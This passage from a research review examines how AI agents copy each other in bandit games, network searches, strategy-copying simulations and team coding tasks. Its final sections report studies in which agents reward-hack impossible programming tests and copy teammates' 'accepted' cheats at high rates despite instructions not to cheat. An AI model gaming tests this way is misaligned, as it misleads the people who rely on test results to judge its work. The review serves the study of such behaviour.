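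A copied behaviour may have passed through many copiers, but it started with an individual learner. If a share p of the population copies, the chance that this learner lived exactly τ generations ago is p^(τ−1)(1 − p). The behaviour is sure to be right if nothing has disturbed the environment since then, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. After a disturbance it is right only half the time, so gains and losses cancel. Adding up all the possible values of τ, a copier's average benefit is

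b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)).

Suppose c = 0.5 and u = 0.1. Individual learners always net 0.5b. The first copier gets 0.9b, because everyone it might copy has just checked the environment. When half the population copies, copiers get 0.82b and the population averages 0.66b, so copying has helped the group. But copiers still do better than individual learners, so their share grows under natural selection until they make up eight ninths of the population. By then copied behaviour is so often out of date that copiers get only 0.5b, and the population does no better than if nobody copied. If everyone copied, the average benefit would fall to zero, and drift would leave a finite population with a single behaviour that was right half the time.

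Rogers lists several assumptions that might not hold in practice. The snerdwumps in his model don't prefer to copy successful individuals, improve what they copy, or judge the available information before deciding whether to copy. According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, Boyd and Richerson later argued that Rogers's result is to be expected if the only benefit of copying is avoiding the burden of learning, and Enquist and colleagues showed that a population can avoid this result if individuals supplement copying with their own learning. AI agents can do all of these things, so only experiments can show whether Rogers's argument applies to them.

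### The social-learning tournament

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) reports a competition that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for deciding when to copy, and received 104 entries. Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent chose to innovate, observe or perform. Innovating revealed the payoff of a random behaviour the agent didn't know. Observing showed it, with some error, what one or more other agents were doing. Performing a behaviour it already knew was the only way to earn a payoff. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

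The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. The organisers hadn't expected this, because innovating took no longer than observing. In the tournament's first stage, 53% of observations also taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

Observing others worked well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow the tournament's distribution with a mean of 1, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five about 2.3. So even an agent that copies someone at random picks from behaviours that others have already filtered. When Rendell et al. changed the simulation so that copiers couldn't benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

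However, the better a strategy did in the tournament, the less its users tended to earn when everyone used it. Heavy copiers depended on other agents' discoveries or on copying errors. In most simulations, an observer occasionally picked up a random behaviour instead of the one it saw, which introduced new behaviours without anyone trying to innovate. When the organisers removed these errors, populations of only pure copiers could no longer keep their payoffs high.

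In a follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) counted the behaviours in these populations. Where agents copied more, the population knew more behaviours but used fewer of them, and used them less evenly. AI agents that store many skill files but run only one also know more behaviours than they use. In the tournament, agents used a wider range of behaviours when payoffs changed more often. Rendell and colleagues suggest that copying helps a population adapt because its members can draw on more knowledge when conditions change. A population that uses few behaviours is therefore not necessarily locked in.

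### Ten agents and 25 arms

Jha and colleagues adapted the tournament for language models. Their first experiment is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. Ten agents each pull one of 25 arms per round for 100 rounds, learning from noisy payoffs which arms are best. In social populations, but not in solo ones, an agent can look up one peer's last arm and payoff before it pulls. All the agents in a population run the same model, so comparing the two kinds of population separates the effect of seeing peers from the similarity that comes from sharing a model.

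Observing uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, whereas in the tournament it used up a round. Each agent can write 4,096 tokens per round. If it uses them all before choosing an arm, it earns nothing.

A simple algorithm earns more here when it can use information from peers. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, with a larger bonus for arms the agent has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. Jha and colleagues' social version also uses this rule to decide whether to observe a peer and which one. Its agents earned 25.7 more than solo UCB agents over the 100 rounds, or about 0.26 per round, mainly because they found good arms sooner.

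None of the three language models showed a clear gain from seeing peers:

| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

With eight populations per condition, only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other two models earned about as much reward as before but used more tokens.

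When a GPT-OSS agent had found at least one arm itself and pulled another it had learned about from a peer, the copied arm was better than its own best find 93.2% of the time. But GPT-OSS's social populations soon used far fewer different arms than its solo populations, and Qwen's used fewer for much of the run. This is close to what Rogers described, in that each copier gains but the group stops looking before it has found the best arm.

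Stopping early can lower payoffs considerably in this game. Jha and colleagues drew the arms' average payoffs from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. With 25 arms, the best arm's average payoff is expected to be about 3.8 and the second best's about 2.8. A population that settles on the second-best arm therefore gets about a quarter less than it could, even if every agent that switched to that arm improved its own payoff.

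The other problem was that agents deliberated too long. Qwen's social agents pulled an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for its solo agents, because they sometimes ran out of tokens while reasoning about whether to observe a peer and which one to observe.

### Forcing agents to search

Jha and colleagues tried a separate fix for each problem in both solo and social populations. To deal with the deliberation, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for choosing an arm. This raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents pulled an arm by about 20 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then earned slightly more with peers than without, but GPT-OSS still earned less.

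To force exploration, the researchers picked 15% of agent-rounds at random. In those rounds, an agent couldn't observe anyone and had to pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen a peer use, if any were left. With this rule, the GPT-OSS social populations spread their pulls over more arms, an increase of 1.27 on the paper's measure. But social populations still didn't reliably beat solo populations under the same rule. Qwen's social agents earned more than before but still slightly less than its solo agents. Ministral's social agents gained 0.33 per round from the rule, while its solo agents gained 1.03. This may be partly because the rule made it harder for Ministral's social agents to finish their turns. The share of rounds in which they pulled an arm fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for solo agents.

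Over 100 rounds, the rule required an agent to try about 15 new arms on average, so too little searching probably doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents also need to weigh what they learn from peers against what they find themselves. The UCB agents have an explicit rule for this, while the language-model agents have to work it out in text every round.

Narrower search doesn't always reduce earnings, at least in the short run, because a population that has stopped searching can do well as long as what it has already found stays good. In another version of the game, agents chose from a continuous range of options, so no group could try them all. Agents on all three models made fewer independent discoveries when they could see peers, yet GPT-OSS agents earned 0.82 more per round when they could see them. That estimate is uncertain, at about 1.7 times its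 standard error, and the gain nearly disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

### Copying skills that agents can improve

Agents can copy a written procedure and then revise it, whereas they can share an arm in the bandit but can't improve it. Jha and colleagues first gave agents a fixed set of eight procedures for scheduling jobs with deadlines. Social agents did better than solo agents that had only their starting procedure. Most of this advantage disappeared once solo agents could pick up any of the eight themselves, so copying helped mainly by giving agents access to procedures they couldn't otherwise have had.

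In the main experiment, populations of five agents worked on a benchmark that tests whether a model follows several precise instructions at once. All agents started with the same skill file. Over 49 rounds, they could revise their skills, test them on 100 training examples, or, in social populations, copy from peers. Jha and colleagues then scored the skills on 200 other examples, counting an answer as correct only if it met every requirement. They ran six populations per condition for each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

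Copying greatly reduced the number of separate discoveries behind the skills in use. In solo populations, the five agents' final skills descended from an average of almost five different first revisions of the starting file. In social populations, they descended from one first revision for GPT-OSS and 2.3 for GLM.

These counts don't show that agents chose the best discovery to build on. GPT-OSS agents observed a peer in 36% of rounds. If five agents copied each other at random at that rate and always ran what they had copied, all their skills would descend from one of the original five within about a dozen rounds on average, through neutral drift alone. Skills with the same origin can also differ a lot, because agents kept revising them. By the end, 83% of the skills that GPT-OSS agents used, and 57% of those that GLM agents used, had at some point been revised by one agent, copied by another,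 and then revised again.

The narrowing did not visibly reduce accuracy, but copying did not clearly improve it either. At equal token use, social populations scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo ones for GPT-OSS and 0.98 higher for GLM, and neither difference is statistically clear. GLM's social populations did improve sooner, averaging 1.3 points higher over the whole run, but the solo populations had largely caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social populations reached similar accuracy with a third fewer tokens. Some of that reduction comes from the experiment's design, because an agent that revised a skill had to spend tokens testing it on 100 examples, while an agent that copied one received the peer's score with it.

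The timing of copying may matter more than the amount. Since GLM agents observed rarely and mostly early, Jha and colleagues guessed that early observation explained the agents' faster start. They tested this by giving agents exactly four observations each, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. GLM populations with spread-out observations finished 2.4 points above those with early ones and 3.0 points above solo populations. GPT-OSS showed a similar but statistically unclear pattern. Spreading out observations also gave agents more to copy. Of the skills that GLM agents copied, 96% differed from the common starting file when observations were spread out, compared with 79% when they were early. This fits Rogers's argument, because copying is more useful after others have spent time searching.

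Jha and colleagues also tested populations in which agents copied according to a fixed rule instead of the language model's judgment. These populations used 76–78% fewer tokens than agents searching alone with the same revision software, and their final accuracy was within about a point of the solo agents'. Choosing peers at random worked about as well as choosing them with UCB, possibly because copying had quickly made all the peers' scores similar.

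*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament for simulated agents, which also included behaviours that a population can improve over time. According to the paper's full title, such improvement favours "conformist outcomes" and "blind copying". When many agents have improved a widely used procedure, a newcomer may do better to adopt it than to start again. Nobody then develops the alternatives, which may start out worse but have more room to improve.

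### Sixteen agents on a grid

The grid experiment by He and colleagues is based on a human study that Mason and Watts published in 2012. Groups of people played the same kind of game, and Mason and Watts arranged the connections between players into eight networks. News took about two steps on average to travel from one player to another in some networks, and nearly four in others.

An earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman had predicted that groups would do better on hard problems when information spread slowly, because when it spreads quickly everybody copies the first decent solution and stops exploring. Mason and Watts found the opposite, and suggested that people copy only partially and imprecisely, which keeps a group varied enough to benefit from information that spreads quickly.

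Other work suggests that the best network depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that well-connected networks do better when members copy the most common solution among their contacts. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), poorly connected networks do better when members mostly copy better performers, and groups that only copy better performers often do worse than if their members had worked independently.

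He and colleagues ran the game with AI agents on the same eight networks and compared the results with data from 232 of the human games. They created 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty. The easiest had a single main peak, and the hardest had eight lower peaks that could trap a group. The agents ran gpt-oss-120b, either with the standard prompt or with the extra sentence asking for a random first choice. The search programs combined all the results available to them into a statistical map of the landscape, and weighed each cell's expected payoff against its uncertainty.

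| Agents | Copying rate | Average distance apart in the last round (cells) | Correlation of copying with earnings | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, standard prompt | 77% | 2–3 | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 2–3 | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Search programs | 74–75% | 2–3 | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 10 | 0.69 | Different landscapes |

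(The ranges in the last column cover the three levels of difficulty. The highest possible payoff was 100.)

Both the search programs and the language-model agents copied more than people did and ended much closer together, but the programs nearly always found the main peak. So the amount of copying can't explain why the language models did worse than the programs. The difference is probably how much of the landscape the groups explored before they converged. The programs were designed to explore uncertain areas, and they suited this task particularly well because nearby cells had similar payoffs.

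The correlations in the table are harder to interpret. Once a search program found the peak, it stayed there, so any neighbours also at the peak counted as copying it for the rest of the game, and all of them earned the top payoff. This alone would produce a high correlation between copying and earnings, so the low correlation for language models is only weak evidence that they ignored payoffs when deciding whom to copy.

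Random starts raised average earnings more than three times as much as moving from the worst network to the best did. The choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points for every kind of AI agent. With random starts, groups in networks that spread news faster earned more, as in the human study. With the standard prompt, the network had no detectable effect, presumably because nearly all the agents began in the centre cell and had nothing new to share with their neighbours after the first round.

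Unlike Jha and colleagues, He and colleagues didn't run any groups of language-model agents that couldn't see one another, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of the convergence came from copying. But with random starts, isolated agents would have seen different parts of the landscape, so all 16 would have been unlikely to end up within a few cells of each other, at least on landscapes with several peaks. The study also used only one model and one prompt template, and its 15 rounds gave agents little time to recover from a bad start.

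### Choosing whom to learn from

An agent can also narrow its search by listening to only one peer. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* by having an agent choose, in each of 50 rounds, which of two simulated peers would answer an arithmetic question. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50% of the time, but the agent had to find this out by trying them. Before each choice, it saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be "underexplored".

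Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and keep it, and in many runs they picked the worse one. The UCB algorithm tried both peers and gradually came to favour the better one. Qwen did particularly badly, often giving peer A nearly all the questions even when A was right only 10% of the time.

An early mistake like this can last because an agent only gets new evidence about the peers it asks. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and then always asks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's recorded success rate is then zero and B's will always be higher, so the agent never asks A again. Choi and colleagues prove a more general version, constructing a case in which the loss of an agent without exploration grows in proportion to the number of rounds.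 With their exploration method, the expected loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number.

Agents behaved similarly when they chose among real AI peers and could revise their answers after reading a peer's. In a group of four different models answering hard science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the most useful of GPT-5's three much weaker peers, but GPT-5 had barely tried the other two. In another test, ten copies of Qwen each received different passages of text, which were reassigned at random for each question so that no peer could be the best source for long. The agents often stuck to one peer anyway, and did worse than when they chose peers at random.

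GPT-5, from 2025, is the strongest model discussed here from these three studies, and most of the others are small open-weight models. All are far behind the frontier of late 2026, and newer models may explore better. But within these studies, more capable models didn't always explore better. In the two-peer test, GPT-5 explored somewhat more than GPT-4 and Qwen but still often settled almost entirely on one peer. In the bandit experiment, GPT-OSS-20B earned more than Qwen3-14B when working alone, but its earnings fell the most when it could see its peers.

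Choi and colleagues also tested whether the problem lay in knowing how to explore or in carrying it out. When one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, in half its runs Qwen2.5-7B mostly chose the worse peer during the last ten rounds, as often as if it had picked one at random at the start and kept to it. When the prompt included the UCB formula, this happened in 23% of runs. When a separate program calculated the UCB scores and Qwen only had to read them and choose, it happened in none.

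## Do users who copy successful setups end up with the same AI agent?

People often choose an AI assistant by seeing which one works well for others. Du, Willis, Zhao and Leibo simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions that worked well for other users. In two of the three games, most users who played in large groups settled on the same setup, while those who played in small groups stayed more varied. Users in small groups also earned far more in all three games.

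### Six setups and three games

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for each game as short programs. Some prompts were for a Collective strategy and used words such as "altruistic", while others were for a Selfish one and used words such as "opportunistic". Pairing each model with each kind of prompt gives six setups. Each user has one setup and plays with a program drawn at random from the many written under it.

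Players cooperate or defect in each round of a game:

- **Public goods.** Each cooperator contributes 1 unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the whole group. Everyone gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but a cooperator gets back only 0.5 of its own unit in a group of four, and 0.03 in a group of 64.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone gets 2 if at least half the group cooperates, and defectors get 1 more whether or not it does. The best total comes from exactly half cooperating.
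- **Common pool.** Players harvest a shared stock, such as fish, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. If all cooperate, they take half the stock and it grows back. If all defect, they take everything in one round and it never recovers.

Users start out evenly spread over the six setups. In each generation they play four games, in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then picks another user at random and adopts that user's setup with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Afterwards, the model and the instruction each have a 0.25% chance of mutating to an alternative. A user whose setup has changed draws a new program from the new setup. Du and co-authors ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations of all runs.

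| Game | Group size | Most common setup | Second most common | All Collective setups | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini Selfish, 27% | Claude Selfish, 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT Selfish, 65% | Gemini Selfish, 16% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT Selfish, 38% | Claude Selfish, 31% | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT Selfish, 80% | GPT Collective, 7% | 9% | 23% |
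| Common pool | 4 | Gemini Collective, 43% | Gemini Selfish, 41% | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude Selfish, 38% | GPT Selfish, 29% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare efficiency appears to run from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%). If so, in the public goods game it equals the share of moves that are cooperative, which means about 96% of moves in groups of 64 were defections. The 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than universal defection, which would score about 24%. Universal defection scores above 0% there because the worst possible outcome is for 31 of the 64 players to cooperate and just miss the threshold.

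### Why small groups did better

Du and co-authors think the difference is probably due to group selection. Collective users are sometimes grouped only with each other by chance, and they may then earn so much that others copy them, even if Collective users in mixed groups do worse than Selfish ones. If half of all users are Collective, a user in a group of four has only Collective partners in about one game in eight. In a group of 64, this happens in about one game in 10¹⁹.

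Collective users can do better only because the programs react to each other. Lucky grouping can't fully explain their success, because a Selfish user is just as likely to land among Collective partners. If all players fixed their moves in advance, a defector in a four-player public goods game would always earn 0.5 more than by cooperating. But Gemini's Collective programs, for example, tend to cooperate only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, so a user who switches to a Selfish program in such a group may lose everyone else's cooperation. In a group of 64, by contrast, one more defector changes the level of cooperation the other programs respond to by less than 2%.

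The results barely changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. With more games, a Collective user is less likely to meet only Collective partners, so the advantage of small groups doesn't seem to depend on a few users with an unusually lucky set of games.

In groups of 64, the collective risk game produced the most uniform population. A player does better to cooperate when its own contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold, which might be expected to preserve a mixture. But once fewer than 31 others cooperate, a cooperator gives up 1 unit and gains nothing. Everyone then earns 1 by defecting, although the average would be 2.5 if half cooperated. Mutation introduces new Collective users in nearly every generation, but far too few at a time to reach the threshold. The shared workspace game had the same kind of trap.

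### How similar the users became

Mutation changes about one user in 200 per generation, or two or three of the 512 users. The population would be uniform most of the time only if the mutation rate were well below the rare-innovation threshold of 1/(N ln N), which is about one in 3,200 for 512 users. The simulation therefore could not have produced a lasting complete monoculture, however strongly users favoured one setup. Mutation would also soon bring back any setup that lost its last user.

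How concentrated the population became depended heavily on β, which sets how strongly users respond to differences in payoff. For groups of 64, the most common setups were:

| β | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | GPT Selfish, 42% | GPT Selfish, 43% | Claude Selfish, 26% |
| 1 | GPT Selfish, 65% | GPT Selfish, 80% | Claude Selfish, 38% |
| 4 | GPT Selfish, 86% | GPT Selfish, 93% | GPT Selfish, 61% |

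So the common-pool population stayed mixed partly because selection was moderate. Nobody knows which β best describes real users, and the model leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, which would slow copying. It also includes only six setups, all popular at the start, so it can't show what happens to the many prompts that have one user each.

In common-pool games with groups of four, welfare was high even though 84% of users had Gemini, split about equally between the two instructions. At β = 4, 87% of users had Gemini Selfish and welfare rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish programs manage the stock well in small groups.

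Users with the same setup can still run different programs. Du and co-authors measured this by recording how each program responded to every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, GPT's Selfish programs cooperated only 9% of the time in this test, but they still differed from each other 80% as much, on average, as random response patterns would.

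But in a large group, most of this variety doesn't affect what the programs do. The GPT Selfish program closest to the average of its set defects in the first round, and stops cooperating for good once fewer than half its opponents have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. Sixty-four copies of it would all defect in every round. With three reliable cooperators, the same program would cooperate from the third round and defect again only in the last. When nearly everyone defects, programs that would respond differently to cooperation all make the same move. Users with the same setup can therefore run different programs, but counting those programs would overstate how differently they behave.

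### What averaging over runs can hide

The averages in these tables also can't show whether users within each run ended up on the same model. If half the runs ended with all users on Claude and the other half with all users on GPT, each model would average 50%, just as if every run had ended in an even split between the two.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier simulation in which language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate. Twelve agents, four with each attitude, copied each other in a Moran process, in which more successful agents are more likely to be copied. There was no mutation, and the process ran until all 12 had the same attitude.

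*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with newer models and 500 runs per condition. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% of runs ended with all agents aggressive, 49% with all cooperative and 49% with all neutral. Every final population was a monoculture, though averaging them over runs would make them look like an even mixture of cooperative and neutral agents. The even split makes sense because cooperative and neutral strategies almost always cooperated with each other and earned nearly the same. Once the aggressive agents were gone, which attitude took over was mostly a matter of chance.

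The standard errors for the simulation with 512 users can be used to check whether each run ended in a monoculture. With 100 runs, the standard error of a setup's average share is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. If every run had ended in a monoculture, a setup averaging 38% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The reported standard error for Claude Selfish in the common-pool game is 2 points, so most runs must have been mixed.

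The same figures give a rough estimate of the matching chance within a run. For each setup, the average of the squared share equals the square of the average share plus the variance between runs. Adding this up over setups gives

average matching chance = Σ (average share)² + Σ (variance between runs).

For the common-pool game in groups of 64, the first sum is 0.26 and the second is about 0.10, though rounding in the standard errors means the second could be from 0.05 to 0.18. Two users in the same run therefore had the same setup a little over a third of the time. The figure is about 0.49 for public goods and 0.66 for collective risk, compared with 0.17 if all six setups were equally common. These estimates may be slightly too low, because averaging over 100 generations smooths out short-term swings.

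The runs still differed a good deal. In the common-pool game, the shares of Claude Selfish and GPT Selfish each had a standard deviation of around 20 points across runs, so which of them led probably varied too. In the other two games, GPT Selfish's share was much higher on average and had a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so it must have led in nearly every run.

### Cooperation in pairs and in groups

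GPT-5.4 Mini's results were very different in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games. With the default prompt, its aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones and took over in 2% of runs. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 22% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two simulations' results differ, but group size is probably part of the reason, because withholding cooperation punishes only the defector in a pair but everyone in a group of 64. Mistakes weakened cooperation in pairs too. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, the same aggressive majority took over in 52% of runs.

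An older experiment shows that outcomes can depend heavily on the starting point. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents repeatedly decided how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received double that amount. After each generation, the better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. On average, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations, while those running GPT-4o did not.

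The Claude average, however, combined three runs in which cooperation took off with two in which it failed. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may collapse if it starts below some threshold. Such a threshold would fit the theory of games with two stable monocultures, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if early generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three most generous first generations 10% of the time.

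### Measuring the difference between runs

A more direct approach is to compare runs with each other. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, where agents recommended songs after seeing how many recommendations each of 48 songs already had. For each of 13 models, they ran eight separate populations of 720 agents per condition. They then measured how much each song's share of recommendations differed between two populations, and averaged this over all pairs of populations and all songs. The result is zero if all populations end up with the same mixture of recommendations, and high if each has its own favourites.

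It was close to zero when agents couldn't see the counts, and rose for every model when they could. When songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did. This held for all 13 models. So copying made outcomes depend on chance early choices, and averaging over the eight populations would have hidden this dependence. The effect was smaller in models with higher scores on a general capability index. These agents followed popularity rather than payoff, so the result doesn't carry over directly to users who copy whatever earns most.

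*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tracked descent within each run of a payoff-based simulation. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Rewriting could produce entirely new prompts, whereas the users had only six setups to choose from, but the line descended from an original agent could not return once it had died out.

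In a market that charged agents for each token they wrote, all the final prompts descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. This never happened in a control condition that replaced agents at random. The largest family, meaning agents whose prompts descended from the same founder, averaged 93% of agents in the token market and 32% in the control. Both conditions replaced about two agents per round, so the difference comes from selection rather than faster turnover. In a market that fined wrong answers instead, the largest family averaged 47%, but fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt, so families had less opportunity to spread.

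The model reworded every copy, but the prompts in the token market still ended up with much the same advice, to answer at once without showing any working. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because wrong answers carried no penalty.

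## Does copying favour good strategies or only accepted ones?

The arithmetic agents in the token market got worse because the market rewarded short answers, whether or not they were correct. Any success-based copying can have this problem. Agents can seldom observe how good a strategy is, so they rely on some sign of success, such as a profit or a passed test, and the population converges on whatever produces that sign.

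Copying still does some good if apparent success is a roughly accurate guide to quality. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated communities of scientists who built theories from data and borrowed parts of each other's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by its fit to the data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against the simulated world. Across 2,301 runs, when scientists more strongly preferred theories that looked successful, their worst theories tended to be better (correlation 0.36) and their best theories tended to be worse (−0.57), while the average hardly changed. Scientists working on the same phenomena also ended up making much more similar predictions. Copying weeded out bad theories, but it left too little variety for the communities to find very good ones.

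Copying based on a less reliable sign of quality can make a whole field worse. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that if careers depend on publishing, research methods that yield more publications will spread even if they yield more false findings. This can happen without any scientist deliberately cheating.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied an extreme case in which passing the tests was a sign of cheating. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting flaws in the grading. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests for ordinary programming problems to contradict the instructions. Vaid's versions usually had one wrong expected answer, so a correct program failed that test and any program that passed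 it had broken the rules.

Vaid instructed agents not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Such instructions can work well on agents working alone. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter prompt to cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of problems from 92% to 1%. In Vaid's first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

The 17 experiments were all preregistered and included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of them ran GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. An automated check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

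In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty. The cause, Vaid found, was a single sentence telling teams that their work would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the agents' own teams produced these records and some problems may be easier to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by fixing the number of accepted cheats in the record:

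| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When the Luna agents could see three accepted cheats, they all made the same choice about whether to follow the rule, which is a complete monoculture in that respect, but their programs may still have differed. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so counting distinct programs would not have shown the convergence.

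### Changing only the label

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and changed only its recorded status. The odds that an agent copied the cheat were about 22 times as high with an "accepted" label as with a "rejected" label, a reversed acceptance or no label. This strong response to the label contrasts with the study by He and colleagues, in which agents copied positions on a grid with little regard to payoff.

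Most of them still copied without it. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment with neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The agents on the wiki similarly copied choices that nothing marked as successful.

Careful review didn't stop the spread either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated (34%), compared with 7% of lone agents in the first experiment. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help, which Vaid recommends as a next step.

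### Permission or method?

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take the label as permission, or because every honest attempt fails and they see that the cheat works. Comparing how agents respond to different labels can't fully separate these explanations, since an agent can infer from "accepted" both that the code passed the test and that the team tolerates it.

The audit line is more informative because it withdrew the approval without giving any reason to doubt that the code passed. With that line, copying fell by 28 percentage points. The loss of permission explains this fall, although fear of a penalty might too. The method itself better explains why 68% still copied.

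Permission also explains why the sentence about acceptance led lone agents to cheat even when they had no cheat to copy. Those agents worked out a method themselves, so the others can't have refrained mainly because they didn't know how to cheat. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning too, though such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% among GPT-4.1 agents and from 61% to 32% among Terra agents, but only from 95% to 81% among Luna agents.

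Vaid also checked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal activity pattern that appears when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told outright), the model scored 0.49 when it saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label made a difference.

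Evidence from outside programming supports this. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule. Suppliers that met the rule cost nearly twice as much as the others. The agents could see all the suppliers, so news about another company taught them no new method. News that a peer had been fined still raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% in one condition. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. Such news also changes the penalty an agent should expect, so the agents may have been calculating risks rather than looking for permission.

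However, when Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat in a snippet with no stated source, cheating rose from 4 to 12 of 60 agents. Telling them it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. Both explanations are probably partly right, with permission explaining most of the label's effect and the supplied method explaining much of the copying that continues despite a rejection.

### One cheater among 256

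Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

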